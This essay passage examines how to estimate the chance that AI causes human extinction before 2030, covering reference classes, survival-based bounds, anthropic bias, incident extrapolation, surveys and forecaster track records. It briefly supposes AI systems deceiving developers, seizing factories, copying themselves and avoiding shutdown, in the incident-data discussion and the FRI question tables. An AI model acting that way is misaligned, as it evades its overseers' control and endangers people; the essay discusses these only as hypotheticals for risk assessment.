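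Even after we choose a class of past events, the same extinctions can give very different estimates of risk, depending on how many species we average over. People who worry about AI often compare it to the arrival of humans, and Freitas-Groff cites an estimate that about half of all large animal species died out after people reached their habitats. That suggests a 50% risk. But humans are one of eight species of great ape, and he knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven, so the average per species is about 6%. Averaging over all of the roughly 450 primate species gives 0.1%.

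The large animals also died out over about 36,000 years. If a species had a constant risk of dying out and a 50% chance of doing so in that time, its risk in any three years would be about 0.006%. Freitas-Groff expects a superhuman AGI to act faster than early humans did, so he bases his ten-year figure partly on calendar time and partly on how much computing an AI could do. The adjustment is reasonable, but these extinctions can't show how large it should be.

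Earlier inventions seem a more natural comparison, but they have the same problem as the clear years. Freitas-Groff looked through a list of historic inventions for those that might have made a reasonable observer fear extinction. None caused it. He then used a relative of Laplace's rule that starts with more weight on very low and very high risks:

P(the next invention causes extinction) = 1/(2 × number of earlier inventions + 2)

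The formula gave 4.5% when he grouped the inventions into broad categories and 0.5% when he counted them separately. These figures correspond to ten categories and about 90 inventions. Splitting "explosives" into dynamite, TNT and so on would therefore make AI look safer without adding any information about AI.

Freitas-Groff also calculated how high the risk could have been without making humanity's survival very surprising. If every category had carried a 37% risk of extinction, humanity would still have had a 1% chance of surviving all ten. Ten successes are therefore weak evidence that the risk is low, even if AI belongs on the list. He suggests treating these figures as upper limits, because the formula ignores everything else we know, including how long humans have survived.

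Together, his comparisons give a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for the probability of extinction caused by AGI by 2070. Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis", because each side answers the other with its own favourite comparison. He replies that some comparisons are more plausible than others, and that listing them shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low figure. He also points out that good forecasters usually start from a base rate and then adjust it. His list is therefore useful to forecasters, but a study that claimed to establish the probability would need a rule for choosing among the comparisons, and he relies on his own judgement for that. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to reference classes applies to his list as well.

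### What 200,000 years of survival can rule out

Humanity's long survival does provide good evidence about natural dangers. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used it to limit the combined risk from asteroids, volcanoes and every other natural cause, including causes nobody has discovered. If the yearly risk is a constant μ, then:

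P(surviving t years) = e^(−μt)

Fossils show that our species has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the risk of extinction from natural causes had been 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would have been about one in a million. At 1 in 87,000 a year, it would have been 10%. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the natural risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000. Counting from the origin of the genus Homo, about 2 million years ago, lowers the probable limit to 1 in 870,000.

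Over three years, these limits come to about 0.02%, 0.003% and 0.0003%. The calculation only rules out levels of risk that would make humanity's survival an extraordinary coincidence, so it doesn't need Laplace's assumption that every level of risk is equally likely at the start. Without that assumption, it gives an upper limit rather than a probability.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues then checked the limits against other evidence. The highest estimate they found for mammals was 1.8 extinctions per million species each year. Homo erectus lasted more than 1.7 million years. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. These figures are all consistent with their limits. The XPT's superforecasters put extinction from natural causes by 2030 at 4 in a million, which is also consistent with the limit based on the genus Homo, about 9 in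 a million over the same eight years.

But the limits apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or declined since our ancestors faced them. Surviving 200,000 years without nuclear weapons is no evidence of how well people will survive now that they have them. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause extinction, then by Kennedy's odds the risk in 1962 was more than four times their most cautious limit. They say the same caution applies to artificial general intelligence.

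Even some natural dangers may have changed. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports the risk researcher Seth Baum's warning that the calculation leaves out the weaknesses of modern civilisation. Early humans did not depend on power grids or international food supplies, for example, so a volcanic eruption might now harm people in ways it could not have harmed them. It might equally do less harm, because eight billion people are now spread across the world.

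The first row of the Laplace table, with its 0.001%, is therefore roughly right for natural extinction. It is no guide to AI.

### Predictions of the end of the world

A sceptic might count failed predictions instead of years or inventions. People have often announced that the world was about to end, and they have always been wrong. If someone collected 200 such predictions, Laplace's rule would give the next one a 1 in 202 chance of being right, or about 0.5%.

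This figure also depends on which predictions go on the list. Suppose 180 of them were religious prophecies and only 20 described a physical way for everyone to die. Someone who thinks AI is comparable only to those 20 would get 1 in 22, or 4.5%. People who worry about AI can also point to machines that exist and are improving, whereas most prophets had no evidence beyond their prophecy. The long history of false alarms is a good reason to ask for evidence before believing a new alarm, but it doesn't determine how strong that evidence is.

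There is a further difficulty, which is that nobody could ever add a correct prediction of human extinction to the list.

### Whether survivors can trust their own history

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this difficulty affects every historical record of events that could have killed us. In their example, a huge volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a million years, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving it.

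Imagine 1,000 planets like this. On 500 of them, the volcano stays quiet. It erupts on the other 500, but people survive on only 50 of those. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, of which 50, or about 9%, have an eruption in their past. If the survivors on all these planets compared their records, they would conclude that the chance of an eruption was 9%, when it was really 50%. With P as the chance of an eruption and Q as the chance of surviving one, the formula is:

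share of inhabited planets with an eruption in their past = PQ/(1 − P + PQ)

If nobody can survive an eruption, Q is zero, and so is this share, however common eruptions are. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in estimates, based on history, of the risk from events that would certainly kill everyone.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that the argument for this bias leaves out a piece of evidence. People are more likely to be alive on safe planets than on dangerous ones, so the fact that we are alive suggests that our planet is safe. He argues that this evidence cancels the bias.

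To see how, suppose there are another 1,000 planets where the chance of an eruption is only 10%. The volcano stays quiet on 900 of them, and people survive on 10 of the other 100. Now suppose your planet has had no eruption, but you don't know whether it belongs to the safer group or the more dangerous one. The safer group has 900 quiet planets and the more dangerous group has 500, so the odds are 9 to 5 that yours is in the safer group. The odds would be the same if eruptions were harmless, because the same planets would be quiet. You can therefore use the quiet record as evidence of safety without adjusting for the people who died.

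The disagreement is about whether being alive should count as evidence. There are 910 inhabited planets in the safer group and 550 in the more dangerous group, so being alive favours the safer group by about 1.7 to 1. A quiet history then favours it by only about 1.1 to 1, because 99% of the inhabited safer planets and 91% of the inhabited dangerous planets have one. Multiplying the two unrounded ratios gives 9 to 5 again. Anyone who thinks being alive is not evidence would use only the ratio of 1.1 to 1 from the quiet history.

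Thomas illustrates the choice with a study of diet. If a researcher looks for ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet, their long lives are only weak evidence that the diet is healthy, because he would probably have found ten such people even if it were unhealthy. If he had chosen ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had lived to 100, that would be good evidence for it. People who believe in the bias think humanity is like the group chosen at 100, since only survivors can study their past. Thomas's argument seems better to me, because nobody searched through many planets and picked ours for having survived. Still, philosophers disagree about how to reason from one's own existence, and a risk estimate shouldn't depend heavily on the answer.

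The fact that only survivors can estimate the risk of natural extinction may not distort the estimates much. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this bias would matter if humans needed a long time to become capable of studying their own history. In their simplest model, this ability appears by chance and could appear at any time. Allowing for the bias then raises their upper limits on the risk by less than a factor of two, however slowly the ability tends to develop. If the risk were very high, the few humans lucky enough to become scientists would usually have done so early and would see a short history behind them, but ours is long. The limits fail only if science almost always takes nearly 200,000 years to develop, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider implausible.

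The dispute matters even less for AI, because the record is so short. If AI had carried a 10% risk of extinction in every year since ChatGPT's release, humanity would still have had a 66% chance of surviving those four years. So even if Thomas is right and survival counts fully as evidence, it lowers the odds of a 10% yearly risk, compared with no risk, by only about a third. Ćirković and colleagues agree that the distant past generally provides little evidence about dangers that people create.

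### Extrapolating from smaller disasters

Researchers can sometimes use smaller disasters to estimate the chance of a larger one that nobody has seen, as astronomers do with asteroids. This works when the same process produces events of every size.

titotal tried the same method on terrorism, using a study of more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years. The number of deaths per attack followed a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in deaths made attacks rarer by about the same factor. Extending the line to the whole human population gave a 3 in a billion chance of extinction from a terrorist attack in the next 50 years.

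titotal advises readers not to take this number seriously. The attacks in the data covered about three tenfold increases in the number of deaths, and reaching the whole population required about seven more. If each increase makes attacks 10 times rarer, seven of them make attacks 10 million times rarer. If each makes attacks 100 times rarer, the total is 100 trillion. The steepness of the line also changed a great deal over the 50 years, and even a slight downward curve could make the answer 1,000 times smaller.

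Freitas-Groff uses a power law for biological terrorism, adapted from a study by Millett and Snyder-Beattie, that gives a 0.056% chance of eight billion deaths in 50 years. That is nearly 200,000 times titotal's figure for all terrorism. Biological terrorism is one kind of terrorism, so it can't be more likely to cause extinction than terrorism as a whole. At least one of the extrapolations must be badly wrong, even though both use power laws.

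There is far less data on AI. Freitas-Groff used a database of AI incidents going back to 1982 and found at most a few dozen in which AI systems had killed people, or fewer than ten by a stricter count. He fitted several curves to the data. With a bell curve, the yearly chance of AI killing eight billion people came out at zero. With a Pareto distribution, a type of power law, it was between 0.002% and 0.01%, depending on whether he counted only direct deaths or also included indirect deaths and people whom governments had used AI to repress.

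None of the curves passed a statistical test of whether it fitted the data. The results also contradicted each other, because the estimated chance of AI killing everyone in a single year was higher than the estimated chance of any AI company doing so if the histories of all the companies since 1982 were rerun. Freitas-Groff calls this a fluke of the curve-fitting and says the exercise is uninformative about extinction.

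Collecting more incidents would improve the statistics on similar incidents, but it might not help estimate the probability of extinction. Suppose self-driving cars sometimes fail to see a pedestrian at night. From a record of a million such accidents, an insurer could predict how many people the cars will kill next year, and perhaps how often a crash will kill ten. The insurer could learn almost nothing from it about whether an AI could deceive its developers, take control of factories and hunt down the last survivors, because the accidents happen when the car sees too little, while the usual extinction scenario requires an extremely capable AI.

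Even if the two kinds of harm had a common cause, the record could make future systems look too safe or too dangerous, because the systems keep changing. A database that begins in 1982 mostly describes AI much weaker than today's, and companies may fix a fault after it kills someone. titotal expects that a curve based on AI deaths would give a very low chance of extinction, but thinks it would describe only current technology.

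Some routes to extinction might suit the method better. If people used AI to design viruses, small and large outbreaks would spread in similar ways, and researchers could study how the number of deaths varied from one outbreak to another. They would still need many outbreaks to draw the curve, and they would have to assume that it extended to an outbreak that killed everyone, including people in isolated communities.

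### Machines that run more than once

Engineers who build a new kind of nuclear reactor or a spacecraft such as the Space Shuttle also have to estimate the risk of an accident that has never happened. They can divide the machine into parts, test how often each part fails and calculate how often the failures would combine to cause a disaster. But they may overlook a way for the machine to fail, just as someone who multiplies the probabilities of the steps to an AI catastrophe may overlook another way it could happen.

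The difference is that people use these machines repeatedly. Suppose engineers calculate that a spacecraft has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being lost on each flight, and two of the first 100 flights end in disaster. If the calculation were right, the chance of losing at least two would be about 1 in 2 million, so almost everyone would conclude that it was wrong. A version of Laplace's rule for records that include failures gives a risk of 3/102, or about 3%, for the next flight. The alternative formula that Freitas-Groff used for inventions gives about 2.5%. The starting assumption matters much less once there are some failures to count.

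Reactors provide evidence even faster because many of them run at once. If 400 similar reactors each run for 25 years, their operators have 10,000 reactor-years of experience to compare with the original estimate. They can also learn from a cracked pipe or a failed pump that doesn't cause a meltdown, because the safety calculation includes estimates of how often those parts should fail.

AI has never caused human extinction, so nobody can check an estimate of its probability against past cases. Each year without an extinction is evidence against the highest estimates, but only weak evidence. Under Laplace's rule of succession, it would take almost 3,000 such years for the chance of extinction in the next three years to fall to 0.1%.

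## Whether forecasters' answers are stable and their skill can be checked

There are no past cases to count, so an estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction before 2030 has to rest largely on forecasters' judgement. For that judgement to be useful, their answers should stay about the same when someone rewords the question. Consistent answers can still be wrong, so there must also be some way to check forecasters' answers against known outcomes.

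### Percentages and odds

Alongside the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveyed 912 college graduates. When asked for percentages, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, FRI asked the same sample for answers in the form "1 in X", after showing them ten examples of probabilities written that way, such as 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president. FRI reported that the medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI.

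Since 5% is 1 in 20, the first estimate fell by a factor of 750,000. The estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000, which in a population of eight billion reduces the expected deaths from 160 million to about 270.

The follow-up both asked for odds instead of percentages and added examples of rare events, so it is hard to know which change mattered. People mostly see percentages between 1 and 99, so someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely but possible might write 2%, yet write 1 in 30 million when asked for odds, because odds remind her of lotteries. Or the examples may have lowered the answers, since anyone who has just read that lightning kills 1 person in 300,000 may feel that extinction ought to be rarer still. A reader of FRI's report suggested separating these explanations by giving one group the rare examples as percentages and another group odds with only common examples,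 such as rolling a five.

In the original survey, the public's median estimate for extinction by AI before the end of 2030 was 0.001%, so people can give very small percentages. The switch to odds might therefore have had less effect on a question about 2030 than it had on the question about 2100, but FRI reported the comparison only for 2100.

It also reported the comparison only for the public. An FRI employee, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because most of the experts had already thought about the risks and superforecasters are used to converting between odds and percentages. Those are good reasons, but even a much smaller effect could matter. If asking for odds lowered the AI experts' answers by a factor of 1,000 instead of 600,000, their median for 2030 would fall from 0.02% to 1 in 5 million, which is below the superforecasters' figure.

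The experts' median was also fragile because recruiting a few different people could have changed it a lot. With 29 experts, the median is the fifteenth-highest answer, and their answers for 2030 varied so widely that the highest was roughly 10 billion times the lowest.

Researchers can also misdescribe the answers they collect. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI had progressed "rapidly", and the average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected it after criticism. The two can be very different. If a panelist were certain that 23% of the panel would call the progress rapid, and equally certain that they would be wrong, she would put the probability of rapid progress at zero.

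### An evening at Harvard

Forecasters should change their estimates when they learn something, but it is worrying if a single evening changes them a lot. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions.

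About 180 people attended, and 89 of them could be matched across both surveys. They estimated the probability that AI causes extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, assuming companies develop AI largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. This overstates the change, because the bands are wide and 54 of the 89 did not change their answer. Of the rest, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

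Newcomers changed their minds most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, while two of the ten who called themselves experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The share of the audience who felt very or completely confident in their answer also rose, from 17% to 28%.

This may be rational, since people should take a good argument into account when they first hear it. But the speaker co-wrote the study, the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and some people may have felt pressure to agree. A persuasive sceptic might have moved the same newcomers in the other direction. Kestin and Soares had no second event to compare, so they measured how persuasive the evening was, not whether it made anyone's estimate more accurate.

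The question also had no deadline. Its lowest band was "under 5%", so even with a 2030 deadline it would have put the XPT's superforecasters and AI experts in the same band, although their estimates differed by a factor of 200.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The usual source for AI researchers' opinions is AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that surveyed them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The best-known edition, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), reports answers that 2,778 researchers gave in October 2023. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026).

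The 5% is now out of date. AI Impacts collected answers for the next edition in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the same question. The median doubled, while the mean rose by only about two percentage points. If most people answer in round numbers, the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few change their minds.

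Neither edition included a question about extinction by 2030. The main question had no deadline, and one version in 2023 specified the next 100 years. IFLScience reported that the typical answer to both versions was 5%. In a post that DailyAI reproduced, AI Impacts said it asks about a topic in several ways for robustness and had found consistent answers.

The answers may be consistent because respondents weren't thinking about timing. A 100-year deadline should lower the probability unless nearly all the danger falls within the century. Many researchers may believe that it does, but 5% may also be what people write when they mean "unlikely but serious", whatever the date. In that case, nobody could work out a figure for 2030 from it.

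Researchers were much less consistent about when AI will be able to do people's work. In the 2024 edition, they gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked when every occupation could be automated, the 50% date was 2098. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first, but it was 56 years later. The gap was even wider in 2023, at 69 years. Portfolio reports that the survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large, though differences in definitions and wording may contribute. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, also warns that different framings of a question produce substantially different results in expert surveys. Wording can therefore affect specialists' answers even on a subject they know far better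 than extinction.

For the 2024 edition of its survey, AI Impacts emailed researchers at 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, about 10%. After it removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 responses remained. The response rate in 2023 was 15%. A reader commenting on Grace (2024), in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey.

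Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is. Her team also found that most groups of researchers responded to the 2023 survey at similar rates. That is somewhat reassuring, but the team can compare only characteristics it knows for the people who didn't answer, and it doesn't know their opinion of AI risk.

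In 2024, 51% of those who answered the extinction questions gave a probability of at least 10%. Among all the invited researchers, the share could be anywhere from about 5%, if all the nonrespondents would have given a lower probability, to about 95%, if they would all have given 10% or more. Neither extreme is likely, but the replies alone aren't enough to determine where the true share lies between them.

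Some respondents refuse to give a number. In November 2026 the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable loss of control over the future, before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University gave 60–80%, and others called the risk low. A third group thought too little was known to make an estimate, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. A median of the numbers would leave out this third group, whose view Narayanan and Kapoor share.

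A survey by the MIT AI Risk Initiative used a deadline closer to 2030. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reported that more than 270 experts gave AI a 10% chance of causing over a million deaths or $100 billion of losses within five years without more safeguards. A cyberattack could cause $100 billion of losses without killing anyone, so this 10% can't be used as a probability of extinction.

AI systems give steadier answers than people do. Kauk put AI Impacts' main question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%. Letting the models reason for longer barely changed their estimates. But 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models probably echo published opinion, so their answers could be consistent without being accurate. He also used only one wording, and the answers might be less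 steady if someone asked for odds instead.

### How the tournament's forecasters have done

The XPT's shorter-range questions provide the best check so far on the people who forecast extinction. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 had resolved, on subjects including AI, nuclear weapons, bioweapons and renewable energy. The table shows how much probability each group had given to the results AI systems later achieved, using figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

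| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. Multiplying the four probabilities in each column shows that the experts gave the actual results about 65 times as much probability as the superforecasters. That ratio overstates the experts' advantage because the results are related, so anyone who expected slow progress in AI was likely to miss all four.

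The experts did worse on climate technology. They expected direct air capture, which removes carbon dioxide from the atmosphere, to reach 0.6 million tonnes a year in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it turned out to be, and again the experts were further off.

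Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. That would put the typical member of the public at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

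Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to predict that the current trend would continue. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, and it did not beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

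A good record on questions where little happens can't show how well a forecaster judges the risk of a rare catastrophe such as human extinction. A rule that always predicts no change, for example, gives extinction a probability of zero, and it will have a perfect record on that question every year that humanity survives.

The scores could still have been useful if the accurate forecasters had agreed about extinction. To test this, FRI divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and long-term risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. With only 38 questions and participants of similar ability, the study could have missed a modest relationship. Members of the public who made better short-term forecasts tended to give lower risks, but this pattern did not appear among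 the experts.

Superforecasters are not always more sceptical than experts. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked a newer panel when an AI system would complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with an 80% success rate. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median answer of 2030 from the experts and 2028 from the superforecasters. In another survey in 2026, FRI asked for the chance that AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The superforecasters' median was 70% and the experts' was 62%.

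The next group of XPT questions will resolve in 2030, too late to help anyone forecast extinction before the start of that year.

### A forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor think track records would help little even if forecasters answered far more questions, because scores hardly penalize people who exaggerate small risks. Suppose one forecaster gives AI extinction a 1% chance and another gives it one in a million. The first might have the better record because she is slightly more accurate about elections and inflation, even if she overestimates every rare disaster by a factor of thousands.

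AI as Normal Technology illustrates this with two imaginary forecasters, F and G. Each forecasts a different set of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Both know the true probability of each event. F always reports it, but G never reports anything below 1%, so she says 1% even when the true probability is one in a million. F is the better forecaster, but how many forecasts would each have to make before there was a 95% chance that F had the better average score?

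The two differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, and these make up 1% of the total. Under the logarithmic rule, F's average advantage on those events is about 0.0025 points. Over all events it is a hundred times smaller:

0.01 × 0.0025 = 0.000025

Luck has a much larger effect on the scores. Narayanan and Kapoor take the variance of a single score to be about 0.1, so after N forecasts the average still varies by chance with a standard deviation of about:

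√(0.1/N)

With 10,000 forecasts, the effect of luck is about 0.003, more than 100 times F's advantage. It takes about 100 million forecasts for luck to shrink to roughly the size of that advantage. Under the Brier rule, F's advantage is roughly 100 times smaller. Because the effect of luck shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, reducing it to that level takes 10,000 times as many forecasts, or about a trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a habit of overestimating rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

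That conclusion is too strong, because comparing average scores on different events finds the error very inefficiently. If F and G forecast the same events, their scores are identical on 99% of them, so the luck on those events cancels out. About 100,000 forecasts each would then be enough to detect the error under the logarithmic rule.

The evaluator could instead ignore the scores and check only the forecasts where G said 1%. The true probabilities for these are spread evenly between 0 and 1%, so the events happen 0.5% of the time, half as often as she says. In 3,100 such forecasts, about 16 events will happen, compared with about 31 if her 1% were right. If the evaluator concludes that her forecasts are too high when he counts fewer than about 22 events, he has roughly a 95% chance of detecting her error and about a 5% chance of wrongly finding one in someone whose 1% forecasts are accurate.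 Since G says 1% about once in every 100 forecasts, she would have to make about 310,000 forecasts in all.

This is still a huge number, but it is about 300 times smaller than 100 million. If organisers asked only about rare events, they would need only about 3,100 questions, which is 18 times as many as the XPT asked.

Testing the probabilities given for extinction by 2030 would take more forecasts, because those probabilities are much smaller. For events that AI experts put at 0.02%, researchers would need about 15,000 forecasts, with none of the events happening, before they could say with 95% confidence that 0.02% was too high. For forecasts of one in a million, they would need about 3 million.

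An insurer might have 15,000 records of house fires, but it is hard to imagine 15,000 separate questions that require the same kind of judgement as extinction by AI, let alone enough people with time to answer them carefully.

### Whether skill carries over to extinction

Even if someone ran the enormous tournament and found a forecaster whose 1% forecasts came true 1% of the time, her questions would have been about floods, coups and factory explosions, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about the election forecaster and the aliens would still apply.

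There are good reasons to doubt that her skill would carry over to forecasting extinction. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, and can correct her habits over thousands of days. Someone estimating the chance of a coup can look up how many there have been. A forecaster of extinction has had no feedback on such questions, and estimates based on the past cases she might start from differ by factors of thousands. Expecting little to change works well on most questions, as the two simple rules demonstrated, but it could also explain why the superforecasters gave an olympiad gold medal only a 2.3% chance.

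The best reply is that forecasting skill includes some general ability, perhaps in weighing evidence or avoiding overconfidence, that carries over from one subject to another. Superforecasters had no special training in most of the XPT's fields, yet they were about as accurate as the experts, and both groups did much better than the educated public. Nobody has a tested record on human extinction, so it makes sense to give more weight to people who have judged other things well.

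This is a good reason to prefer a superforecaster's estimate to a randomly chosen person's. But it doesn't help much in choosing between forecasters with good records, because accuracy in the XPT was unrelated to whether participants gave higher or lower probabilities. Even the most accurate quarter of participants gave very different probabilities.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that skill at forecasting AI milestones can be tested. For example, FRI's 2026 panel predicted the length of the longest software task an AI system would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. That length was 1.5 hours when the survey began in April, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. Researchers can check such a forecast within months and ask the same people again the next year.

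Milestones have to be chosen carefully, though. On Metaculus, people gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that estimate but thought it meant little for policy, because passing exams doesn't show that an AI can do a job, much less overpower humanity.

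A forecaster with a long record on better milestones should be taken seriously on when very powerful AI will arrive. That is the first step in the four-step calculation for 2030, and its low and high inputs were 5% and 60%. Even if her record persuaded everyone to accept the same figure for that step, differences in the other three inputs would still make the high total 30,000 times the low one.

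## What evidence gathered before 2030 could change the estimate

Two people who disagree about the risk today might still agree on which future events should raise or lower their estimates. Their estimates could then converge as they learned whether those events had happened. FRI looked for such events in two studies.

### What sceptics and worried experts expected to change their minds

FRI ran the first study in April and May 2023, and Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried expert spent 31. Both groups estimated the probability that by 2100 AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics'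 median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried experts' median fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six who lowered their estimates said they did so because AI risk had started getting attention from policymakers and the public after GPT-4's release.

Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain why they still disagreed so much. In other fields, scientists who work with their opponents often report mixed results too. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said beliefs had changed, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% gave more complicated answers.

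Participants also proposed questions that would mostly have answers by 2030. For each one, they estimated the chance of a yes and what they would think the risk was if the answer was yes. If U is the catastrophe and C is the event in the question, their answers have to satisfy:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + P(not C) × P(U | not C)

In the study's example, Alice puts the risk at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will be found copying itself and avoiding shutdown by 2030, in which case she would raise her estimate to 28%. Otherwise she has to lower it to 15.7%, because her two possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average to her current one (0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%). FRI scored each question by how much a person would expect to learn from the answer, as a share of what she would expect to learn from being told whether the catastrophe happens. Alice's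 question scores only about 2%, but it would have been among the highest-scoring questions for the worried experts.

The formula also limits the probability a sceptic can give to a large rise in her own estimate, as in Hickman's cyberattack example. If she puts the risk at 0.1%, she can't think there is more than a 10% chance that she will later raise it above 1%.

The table gives the median answers to seven of the questions. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. "Alignment" means giving AI systems the goals their developers want.

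| Event by 2030 | Worried experts: chance of event | Their risk by 2100, if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance of event | Their risk by 2100, if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.10% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
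| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 5% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The median XPT superforecaster puts extinction by AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| Countries enforce a pause in AI development for at least six months | 5% | 9% / 21.8% | 3% | 0.09% / 0.10% |
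| The US government requires testing before deployment | 80% | 21% / 21% | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

The medians can come from different people, so they don't fit the formula exactly.

Each side's most informative question was whether people who already agreed with it would change their minds. The sceptics would raise their estimate to 1% if superforecasters became more worried, but wouldn't move at all if alignment researchers became less worried. This may be reasonable, since a trusted colleague who changes her mind has probably learned something. But it means both groups were partly waiting for someone in either group to find evidence that nobody could yet describe.

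The question about METR was the best for bringing the two sides' estimates together. If METR found these abilities, the sceptics would raise their estimate tenfold, while the worried experts would hardly change theirs because they already thought this result fairly likely. If it didn't, the worried experts would lower theirs slightly. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would, on average, reduce the gap between a typical pair of sceptic and worried expert from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, about 5%.

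These results can't be applied directly to extinction before 2030. Both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would exceed people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, so they saw faster progress in coding or robotics as weak evidence about the risk by that date. Whether such systems will arrive before 2030 is much less certain, so the same evidence should matter more to an estimate of the risk by then. When FRI asked in 2023 when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median answer was 2045 among the worried experts and 2450 among the sceptics. A worried expert who now thought this would happen in 2029 would have to raise her estimate for 2030 considerably, even if her estimate for 2100 stayed the same.

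### Searching for better warning signs

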